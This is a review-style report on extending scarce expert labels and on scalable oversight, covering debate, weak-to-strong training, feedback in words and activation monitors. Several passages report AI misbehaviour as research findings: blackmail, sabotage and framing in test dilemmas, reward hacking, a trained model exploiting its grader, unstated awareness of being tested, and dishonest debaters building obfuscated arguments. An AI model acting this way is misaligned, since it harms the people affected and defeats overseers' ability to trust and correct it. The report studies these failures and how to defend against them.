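An explanation method revealed one possible sign that a prediction is wrong. In correct predictions, a few amino acids contributed most of the score, and they were often ones known to matter for the reaction. In all three groups of errors, no part of the sequence stood out. These are group averages, so it isn't clear how many individual errors the method would catch.

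The corrections were slow to be published. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) reports that the critique was rejected several times. According to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025), the original paper had 22,000 views, far more than the critique's preprint.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) removed an entire subclass of enzymes from the training data and tested whether a classifier could predict its broad class, the first part of the EC number. Averaged over 60 such subclasses, accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 26.6% for a method based on three-letter fragments and 14.3% for guessing. The features evidently contain some information about unseen kinds of enzymes, but not enough to label them reliably, even by broad class.

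### When can reviewers stop reading?

Systematic reviews raise a different problem, because people read the important cases themselves. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as how accurate a blood test is. A broad search may return thousands of abstracts, few of them relevant. As in legal review, researchers read the abstracts in the order a model ranks them and must decide when to stop.

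Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical test for this in 2020. Reviewers stop following the ranking at some point and read the remaining abstracts in random order. Suppose they have found r relevant abstracts, N remain unread, and the target recall is τ. They have missed the target if the number of relevant abstracts still unread is more than

r(1 − τ)/τ.

With 95 found and a target of 95%, this comes to 5, so six or more unread relevant abstracts would mean failure. If exactly K remain, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

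C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n abstracts from N. When this chance falls below 5% for K = 6, the reviewers can reject the possibility that they have missed the target, and stop. With 2,000 abstracts unread, they need a sample of about 790 with no relevant abstracts. If one turns up, they need about 1,040.

The test is an audit of the excluded pool, and it has the same weakness when positives are rare. With 950 relevant abstracts found and 20,000 unread, failure would mean that at least 51 relevant abstracts were missed. A sample of about 1,140 unread abstracts with no relevant ones among them would rule that out. The unread pool is ten times as large, but the sample is less than 50% larger.

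Repeated checking weakens the guarantee. Suppose the reviewers in the smaller example run the test after every abstract and stop the first time it passes. If seven relevant abstracts are left, they have about a 6% chance of stopping too early, instead of 5%. They can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or using a test designed for repeated checking.

### Learning when to stop

Other methods require less reading but don't provide the guarantee. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a network on past reviews in which the relevant abstracts were already known. The method divides a ranking into 100 batches and uses the network after each batch to determine whether to continue reading. The network's inputs are the share of relevant abstracts in the batches read so far, a classifier's estimates for the unread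 ones, and the target recall.

Training rewards the network for approaching the target and penalises it for reading further. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson also changed the reward to make a version that favours recall over saving work. The table shows results for three collections of medical reviews at a recall target of 90%. Each cell lists the average recall, the share of reviews that reached the target, and the share of abstracts read.

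| Collection | Standard version | Version favouring recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 94% / 77% / 6.5% | 95% / 87% / 12.6% |
| 2018 | 87% / 70% / 7.3% | 96% / 83% / 15.6% |
| 2019 | 84% / 70% / 5.6% | 97% / 90% / 14.7% |

The standard version read about as little as a rule with perfect knowledge would have, which was 6–7% of the abstracts. But it missed the target in roughly a quarter of the reviews, even in the collection where average recall was above 90%. Reading about twice as much reduced the failures without ending them. (The version favouring recall also did without the classifier, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.)

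A reviewer with a new topic can't tell from these figures whether the method will fail on it. The success rates are also uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points, because each collection had only about 30 test reviews. The method makes most sense where missing a study would do little harm.

### Stopping when the answer is settled

Recall may be the wrong target, because a few large studies can settle a question so that dozens of small ones would not change the answer. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) therefore proposes stopping screening when the conclusion looks secure. Fletcher and Stevenson used 135 outcomes from reviews of diagnostic tests and asked whether each test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) exceeds 75% and whether its false-positive rate is below 10%.

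Their better method, Confidence Boundary, updates the estimate after every relevant study and stops when the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. Harmonic Shrinkage uses only the estimates and requires a smaller distance from the threshold as studies accumulate. The table compares both methods with two older rules. The knee rule stops when relevant abstracts become much less frequent, and S-CAL, the method from legal review, estimates how many there are in total. The first figure in each pair is for the false-positive rate and the second is for sensitivity.

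| Rule | Same conclusion as with all studies | Abstracts left unread | Relevant abstracts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence Boundary | 97.0% / 92.6% | 85% / 74% | 31% / 42% |
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 88.9% / 80.7% | 96% / 93% | 18% / 18% |
| Knee | 99.3% / 98.1% | 75% / 75% | 91% / 91% |
| S-CAL | 100% / 100% | 60% / 60% | 98% / 98% |

Finding 31% of the relevant studies was usually enough to answer the question about false positives. For sensitivity, however, the knee rule saved slightly more reading than Confidence Boundary, reached the right conclusion more often, and found over twice as many of the relevant studies. This makes the case for the new method weaker than its low recall figures suggest.

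Confidence Boundary does have one advantage over the knee rule. It led to the appropriate choice between stopping and reading on for 80% of the sensitivity outcomes, compared with 59% for the knee rule. This matters because even the full set of studies sometimes leaves the answer uncertain, and stopping early then gives a false impression that the question is settled.

The hospital could use the same idea if it only needs to decide whether more than 1% of answers are dangerous. A random sample may settle that long before anyone has found most of the dangerous ones. The audit would need an interval that stays valid under repeated checking, and any dangerous answers it missed would remain.

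### Keeping the votes of galaxy classifiers

In astronomy, models can extend annotators' disagreement to new cases, as well as their labels. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers answer questions about images of galaxies, such as whether a galaxy has spiral arms. Several people answer each question, and the project keeps the vote counts. Zoobot, a family of neural networks trained on those votes, extends the answers to galaxies that few or no volunteers have seen.

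Suppose 28 of 40 volunteers see spiral arms in one galaxy and seven of ten see them in another. A majority label would be "spiral" for both, and the network would learn that both are certain. Training on the counts instead minimises

−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p),

where k of n volunteers said yes and p is the predicted share. This is smallest at p = 0.7 for both galaxies, but it rises four times as steeply around that value for the first, because it has four times as many votes. The network learns that the answer is disputed, and it gives more weight to the galaxy that more people examined. Zoobot goes a step further and predicts a range of plausible vote shares, which can be wide for an unfamiliar image.

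A hospital with three specialists could store "two of three said dangerous" and train a model on that, so that a disputed answer isn't extended to other cases as a confident label. But votes show only the disagreement among people who saw the same evidence. If a galaxy image is too blurred to show spiral arms, all 40 volunteers may agree that there are none. Volunteers also aren't experts, so a network that predicts their votes perfectly can still be wrong about the galaxy.

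### Can anyone find the errors later?

The three fields differ mainly in what happens to a label after someone or something assigns it.

| | Protein databases | Study screening | Galaxy surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to check a label later | Often needs an experiment | Read the abstract or the study | Look at the image again |
| Record of origin | Often missing or outdated | Reviewers' decisions are separate from scores | Votes are separate from predictions |
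| Do predictions become sources? | Yes, routinely | Normally no, since reviewers' decisions train the ranking | No, if training uses only votes |

Screening errors take the least effort to confirm but can be hard to find, because nobody has a reason to open an unread abstract. Protein errors are visible but look exactly like correct labels. In both cases, easy access to the data helps little unless something directs an expert to the right record.

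Schnoes and colleagues recommend evidence codes, which are short standard tags that record what supports a label. For example, the tag "Inferred from Direct Assay" marks a function that someone has tested. A program can then use only entries with that tag as sources, which breaks the chains in the percolation model. Programs can't rely on words such as "probable", because people use them differently.

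In the hospital's records, such a tag would separate expert labels from propagated ones, and another field would identify the seed case each propagated label came from. If the specialist later reverses a seed label that had spread to 100 answers, the hospital can withdraw those 100 labels and label the answers again. A probe's scores have no single source case, since every seed label affects every score. The hospital therefore has to record the probe's version and the seed set used to train it. If a seed label is corrected, the hospital has to retrain the probe and rescore the whole collection.

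## How does propagation compare with scalable oversight proposals?

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people lack the time or the ability to judge. A specialist can tell whether one of the chatbot's answers is dangerous but has no time to read 50,000 of them. If the chatbot proposed a treatment for a disease that nobody understands, no specialist could say whether the treatment was sound, even with unlimited time.

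In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) point out that much research on scalable oversight assumes the work is too difficult for any human to judge. They instead study the case where people could judge each output but don't have time to judge them all. Propagation also addresses this lack of time, because it can't start without cases that an expert can label.

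Propagation could help with cases that no expert can judge only if labels from easy cases also held for hard ones. The evidence is mixed even where somebody can check. Checkervarty's probes transferred well between kinds of cases for some concepts and barely at all for others. If nobody can label the hard cases, the hospital can't use an audit sample to find out whether its labels carried over.

Researchers therefore use a stand-in called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. People who lack the expertise for a task supervise a capable model, and experts check the result. In the hospital, junior doctors could label the easy answers, a probe could extend their labels to hard ones, and the specialist could check the probe's labels. Success would show that a probe can correctly label answers the junior doctors can't judge. It would be encouraging but weaker evidence that a probe trained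 on the specialist's labels can do the same for answers the specialist can't judge.

### Truth or the expert's opinion?

A direction fitted to expert labels may track either what is true or what the expert would say. The two are the same on every case the expert gets right, so we can't determine from those labels which one the direction tracks.

Suppose the model represents both real danger and the specialist's opinion of it, and the specialist mislabels 10 of the 500 seed cases. A direction that tracks real danger fits 490 of the labels, while one that tracks the specialist's opinion fits all 500, so training favours the opinion. If the specialist made no mistakes, both directions would fit all 500 labels, so cleaning the seed labels removes the evidence for the wrong direction without adding any for the right one. The choice between them would then depend on something else, such as which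 one produces larger differences in the activations.

The choice between the opinion direction and the truth direction matters on hard cases. If the specialist is right on only 60% of them, the opinion direction is also right on 60%, while the truth direction is right on all of them. An audit by the same specialist measures agreement with the specialist, so it would score the opinion direction at 100% and the truth direction at 60%, and the hospital would discard the more accurate probe.

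The hospital can tell the two directions apart only on cases where the truth comes from a source other than the specialist, such as patients' later outcomes. Among 50 hard answers with known outcomes, the specialist would get about 20 wrong, and the two directions give opposite labels on those. Among 50 easy answers, with a 2% error rate, the specialist would get about one wrong. The hospital should therefore use its outcome checks on cases that specialists find difficult.

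Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned, even where its supervisors would not notice a false report. It affects every method that trains on human judgments.

### Is oversight mostly a matter of cost?

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that people focus too much on actions that no human could ever understand. In the more central case, people could eventually understand any single action of an AI system, but understanding all of them would take too long. Scalable oversight is then meant to get better judgments from the same amount of human time.

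Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of expert time and its AI agents take a million actions. If the experts review every action, they have 36 seconds for each and would miss any well-hidden flaw in a piece of code. If they review a random 1% instead, they have an hour for each. Shlegeris thinks it may be best to train early powerful models on far fewer and far more expensive labels than companies use today, especially if larger models learn more from each label.

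Even affordable labels can arrive too late, for example when an agent has to wait for a reviewer's approval before it acts. Propagation is fast because a probe scores a case almost as soon as the model has processed it.

Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would use up a project's whole budget. The argument depends on the expectation that early dangerous models won't be much smarter than people. The cost view is clearly right for the hospital's 50,000 answers, but it is less convincing for research done by AI systems that are better than their supervisors.

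A small experiment could show which shortage the hospital faces. Several specialists spend three minutes judging each of 30 disputed answers, then an hour reconsidering each one with the medical literature at hand. If their verdicts converge, they probably lacked time, but if they remain just as divided, more hours are unlikely to help.

### Judging arguments or parts

Most proposals for scalable oversight ask the expert for something other than a label on a whole case.

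| Method | What the expert does | Where the expert's mistake ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Labels some cases | In the labels of similar cases |
| Debate and critique | Judges arguments about a case | In the verdict, and in debaters trained to win such verdicts |
| Task decomposition | Judges parts of a case | In every conclusion that relies on the part |
| Partitioned supervision | Says which option is wrong | In the estimated accuracy, multiplied |
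| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Accepts a weak teacher's labels | In the student, if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern |
| AI feedback from principles | Writes rules | In every case the rule covers |

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. In critique, one system points out flaws for a person to check. Both rely on the assumption that a flaw is easier to recognise than to find.

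Suppose an argument for a treatment has 1,024 steps, and one of them is false. The honest debater says which half contains the false step, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the specialist has only one step to read. If the specialist judges single steps correctly 95% of the time, the verdict is right 95% of the time, even though the specialist could never have checked the whole argument.

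The saving disappears if the honest debater can't find the false step. A dishonest system might build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, whose conclusion is clearly wrong but whose flaw nobody can locate. An honest debater who has to guess would pick the right step once in 1,024 attempts. One commenter on Shlegeris's post, who works on debate, agreed that oversight is largely quantitative but said obfuscated arguments bring back other kinds of difficulty. They are the strongest objection here to the quantitative view, because giving the specialist more time to read single steps doesn't help if nobody knows which step to read.

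Experiments with handicapped judges are encouraging so far. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) cites work by Khan and colleagues in which more persuasive AI debaters led such judges to better verdicts. The questions had known answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when both debaters know far more than anyone who could check them.

Task decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for a person to judge, but errors on the parts add up. If the specialist judges 20 parts and has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 33%. Splitting the task can also hide a problem. Two drugs may each be at a safe dose but dangerous together, and a reviewer who sees one drug at a time will approve both.

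A commenter on Shlegeris's post adds that a reviewer who judges a large part may be assuming that the AI system solved the smaller problems inside it, and might never check them. To measure how often that assumption is wrong, the hospital would have to judge some complete tasks as well as parts.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, and each expert knows only one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking such experts to identify an answer that is wrong. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart problem. Yin and colleagues call this kind of judgment a complementary label, and show how to estimate a model's accuracy from complementary labels alone.

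A simple case shows how that is possible. Suppose each question has K options, one of them right, and the expert rules out one of the wrong options at random. If the model's answer is right, the expert never rules it out. If it is wrong, the expert rules it out with probability 1/(K − 1). Let q be the share of questions on which the expert rules out the model's answer. The accuracy is then

A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

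On 1,000 questions with four options each, a model that is 80% accurate gives 200 wrong answers, and experts rule out about 67 of them. Multiplying 67 by three gives roughly the original 200.

In this simple case, it takes (K − 2 + A)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. When A = 0.8, that is 3.5 labels with four options and 11 with ten. The method is worthwhile only if ruling out an option is much quicker than finding the right answer, or if nobody can find the right answer.

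Expert mistakes also have a magnified effect on the estimate. If experts wrongly rule out the correct option on 2% of questions, the estimate for the model with 80% accuracy falls to about 76% with four options and 66% with ten. The ruled-out option must also be chosen at random, and a cardiologist who always rules out heart disease doesn't meet that requirement. Sending each question to a randomly chosen specialist solves this if each option falls within one specialist's field. Sometimes the correct option will be in the chosen specialist's field, and the specialist will then give an ordinary label. Yin and colleagues also derive estimators that combine ordinary labels with ruled-out options.

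This method partly addresses the shortage of knowledge, because no single expert has to know the answer, though someone must still know enough to rule out each option. Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to design an AI agent automatically, and they report that the agent performed better as a result.

### Weak teachers and a fixed budget

Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that the student does better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that the student often does, because large pretrained models tend towards correct answers even when their training labels are unreliable. S-CAL may have improved on its teachers in the same way in litigation, when it agreed with the expert more than they did. However, the student still learns the mistakes its teacher makes consistently.

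Mallen and Belrose tested how to divide a budget between correct labels, assumed to cost $1 each, and weak labels, assumed to cost $0.10. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They trained the student, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the student's average accuracy on three yes-or-no reading and common-sense tasks, using the best mixture of labels for each budget.

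| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 63% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on small budgets, buying only correct labels worked best on large ones, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, the best mixture had nine weak labels for each correct one, or about 1,200 weak and 135 correct labels if it used the whole budget.

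The largest gain in the last column, 5 points at $65, came from putting two solved examples in front of each case during training. Every label at that budget was weak, so the gain did not come from mixing good and poor labels. The quality of the examples hardly mattered, so they probably helped by identifying the task. This fits Tillman and Mossing's finding that adding a question to the text reduces the number of labels a probe needs.

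Using the correct labels on the student's most uncertain cases gave 79% at $257, two percentage points more than choosing cases at random, but no clear gain at the other budgets. It also requires experts to wait until the first stage of training finishes, the kind of delay Shlegeris warns about.

The prices leave out the cost of training the weak labeller. Mallen and Belrose first trained it on 8,000 correct labels, which would cost $8,000 at their own price, about twice the largest budget in the table. A hospital without such a labeller would have to build one, hire junior doctors or use propagated labels.

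Larger student models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's existing knowledge, but it elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. These models had probably learned the answers before training on the labels, which were needed only to indicate which question to answer.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company had its model Claude search for better ways to use weak models as teachers. In a follow-up, Claude looked for training fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as violating privacy, and improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten. Automating this research saves researchers' time, but the benchmarks still have to represent what people want.

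### Feedback in words

An expert can also explain what is good or bad about an output, which takes longer than labeling it but provides more information. Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks without clear right answers. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. A stronger model, Claude Opus, took the expert's role and wrote a detailed assessment and a score for each output.

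The expert assessed only some outputs, and a copy of the weaker model learned from those assessments to act as the grader during training. Over time, the model being trained began to produce outputs that this grader scored highly but the expert disliked, which can also happen when probes are used as rewards. Ye and Benton therefore periodically collected new expert assessments of the model's latest outputs and used them to update the grader.

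The table compares each method with training directly on the expert's scores, which took over 100,000 grades. It shows how much of the improvement from direct training each method recovered and how many times fewer expert grades it needed.

| How the grader learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Written rubric based on the expert's assessments | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | 35%, 30 times fewer |
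| Fine-tuning, fewer assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics did not help Haiku, which was already a reasonable grader with the original instructions. Fine-tuning worked well for both models. But when the grader learned only from the scores, without the expert's reasons, the trained model began to exploit it within 200 steps after every update, even though the grader had received as many assessments as the version that recovered the full improvement on stories. This is good evidence that an expert's reasons contain information that labels lack.

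Ye and Benton counted assessments, not the time a person would take to write them, so their result doesn't show that a specialist should write fewer, longer ones. Even fifty times fewer assessments meant about 3,000, which would take a specialist 500 hours at ten minutes each, and twenty times fewer means about 7,500. Choosing outputs that the grader was unsure about, or on which it disagreed with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

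This experiment would not reveal the expert's mistakes, because the same model provided the feedback and measured the result. If Claude Opus overrated a certain style of story, the student would learn that style and score well for it. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. A human expert might be less consistent than a model.

### Rules, cases and reasons

People can write principles and have a model apply them, instead of judging outputs themselves. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written list of principles to produce training examples and to choose between answers. One rule can cover thousands of cases, including some its author never imagined. If a rule gives the wrong maximum dose for children, however, every judgment that relies on it will be wrong. Correcting the rule is easy, but the hospital then has to relabel the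 cases and retrain the model.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. It used fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model did so after different kinds of training, all on text that Claude models wrote.

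| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

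In the "final rewrite" step, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The advice had almost no effect without this step. It is a form of AI feedback based on principles, and it seems to have contributed more than the choice of situations.

The advice data is the most relevant to propagation because it looks so different from the test. In this data, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, yet training on it reduced Claude's own misbehaviour. Claude also did better on a broader automated audit than it did after training on dilemmas like those in the test. The two situations might have been far apart in activations and embeddings, in which case labels would not have spread between them.

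This doesn't prove that reasons were the cause, because the prompts that produced ethical reasoning also told Claude to be honest and to leave important decisions to people, so the answers differed in other ways too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the idea on small models with simple behaviours, such as putting the final answer in a box, and also found that training with the reason generalised better.

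Outside alignment, the results are less consistent. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on both labels and explanations, and only one consistently beat training on labels alone. That method calculated the label error separately from the explanation error, so the label had its own weight in training. A hospital that collects the specialist's reasons should therefore test whether its training method benefits from them.

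According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), some researchers want to align AI systems the way common-law courts develop law, by agreeing on particular cases and generalising from them. One argument for this approach is that people can often agree that an answer is dangerous while disagreeing about the principle it violates. When the article appeared, nobody had yet used the method to train a language model, so there is no result to compare with Claude's.

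### Monitoring what a model doesn't write

Most of these methods judge what a model writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), on the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, says this may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers monitors that inspect activations more urgent than before. Anthropic already runs some in production, based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet trust them as a main safeguard.

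*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this type. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both train until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This training needs no expert labels. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score, as it happens.

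Such monitors can detect problems that an expert would miss when reading the output, which makes them hard to audit. Suppose a probe is trained on cases where the cheating is visible in the text, and then correctly flags a case where it isn't. An expert who reads only the text will count that flag as a false alarm. To check it, the expert needs other evidence, such as logs of the agent's actions.

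### Where the methods combine

Debate, critique and decomposition help an expert make a judgment, which propagation then extends to other cases. The hospital can therefore use these three methods when labeling the seed set, where one wrong label may spread to a hundred answers. Propagated labels can also replace the weak labels in the first of Mallen and Belrose's two stages, leaving the specialist's labels for the second. CheXbert was trained in the same order, first on rule-based labels and then on radiologists' labels.

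Better judgments can also correct quicker ones. Suppose the specialist has 50 hours, a quick label takes three minutes, and a verdict assisted by AI critics takes 30. The specialist could reach 100 assisted verdicts, or could quickly label 500 random answers and then reach assisted verdicts on a random 50 of those. Prediction-powered inference can combine the two kinds of judgment, with the quick labels as f and the assisted verdicts as Y.

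If the correlation between them is 0.8, the combination estimates the rate of dangerous answers about as precisely as 118 assisted verdicts would, slightly better than 100. If the correlation is 0.6, the combination is only as precise as about 74 assisted verdicts, and the specialist should skip the quick labels. A pilot in which the specialist judges a few dozen answers both ways would give a rough idea of the correlation. The estimate corrects towards the assisted verdict, so a critic that consistently misleads the specialist in one direction will bias it.
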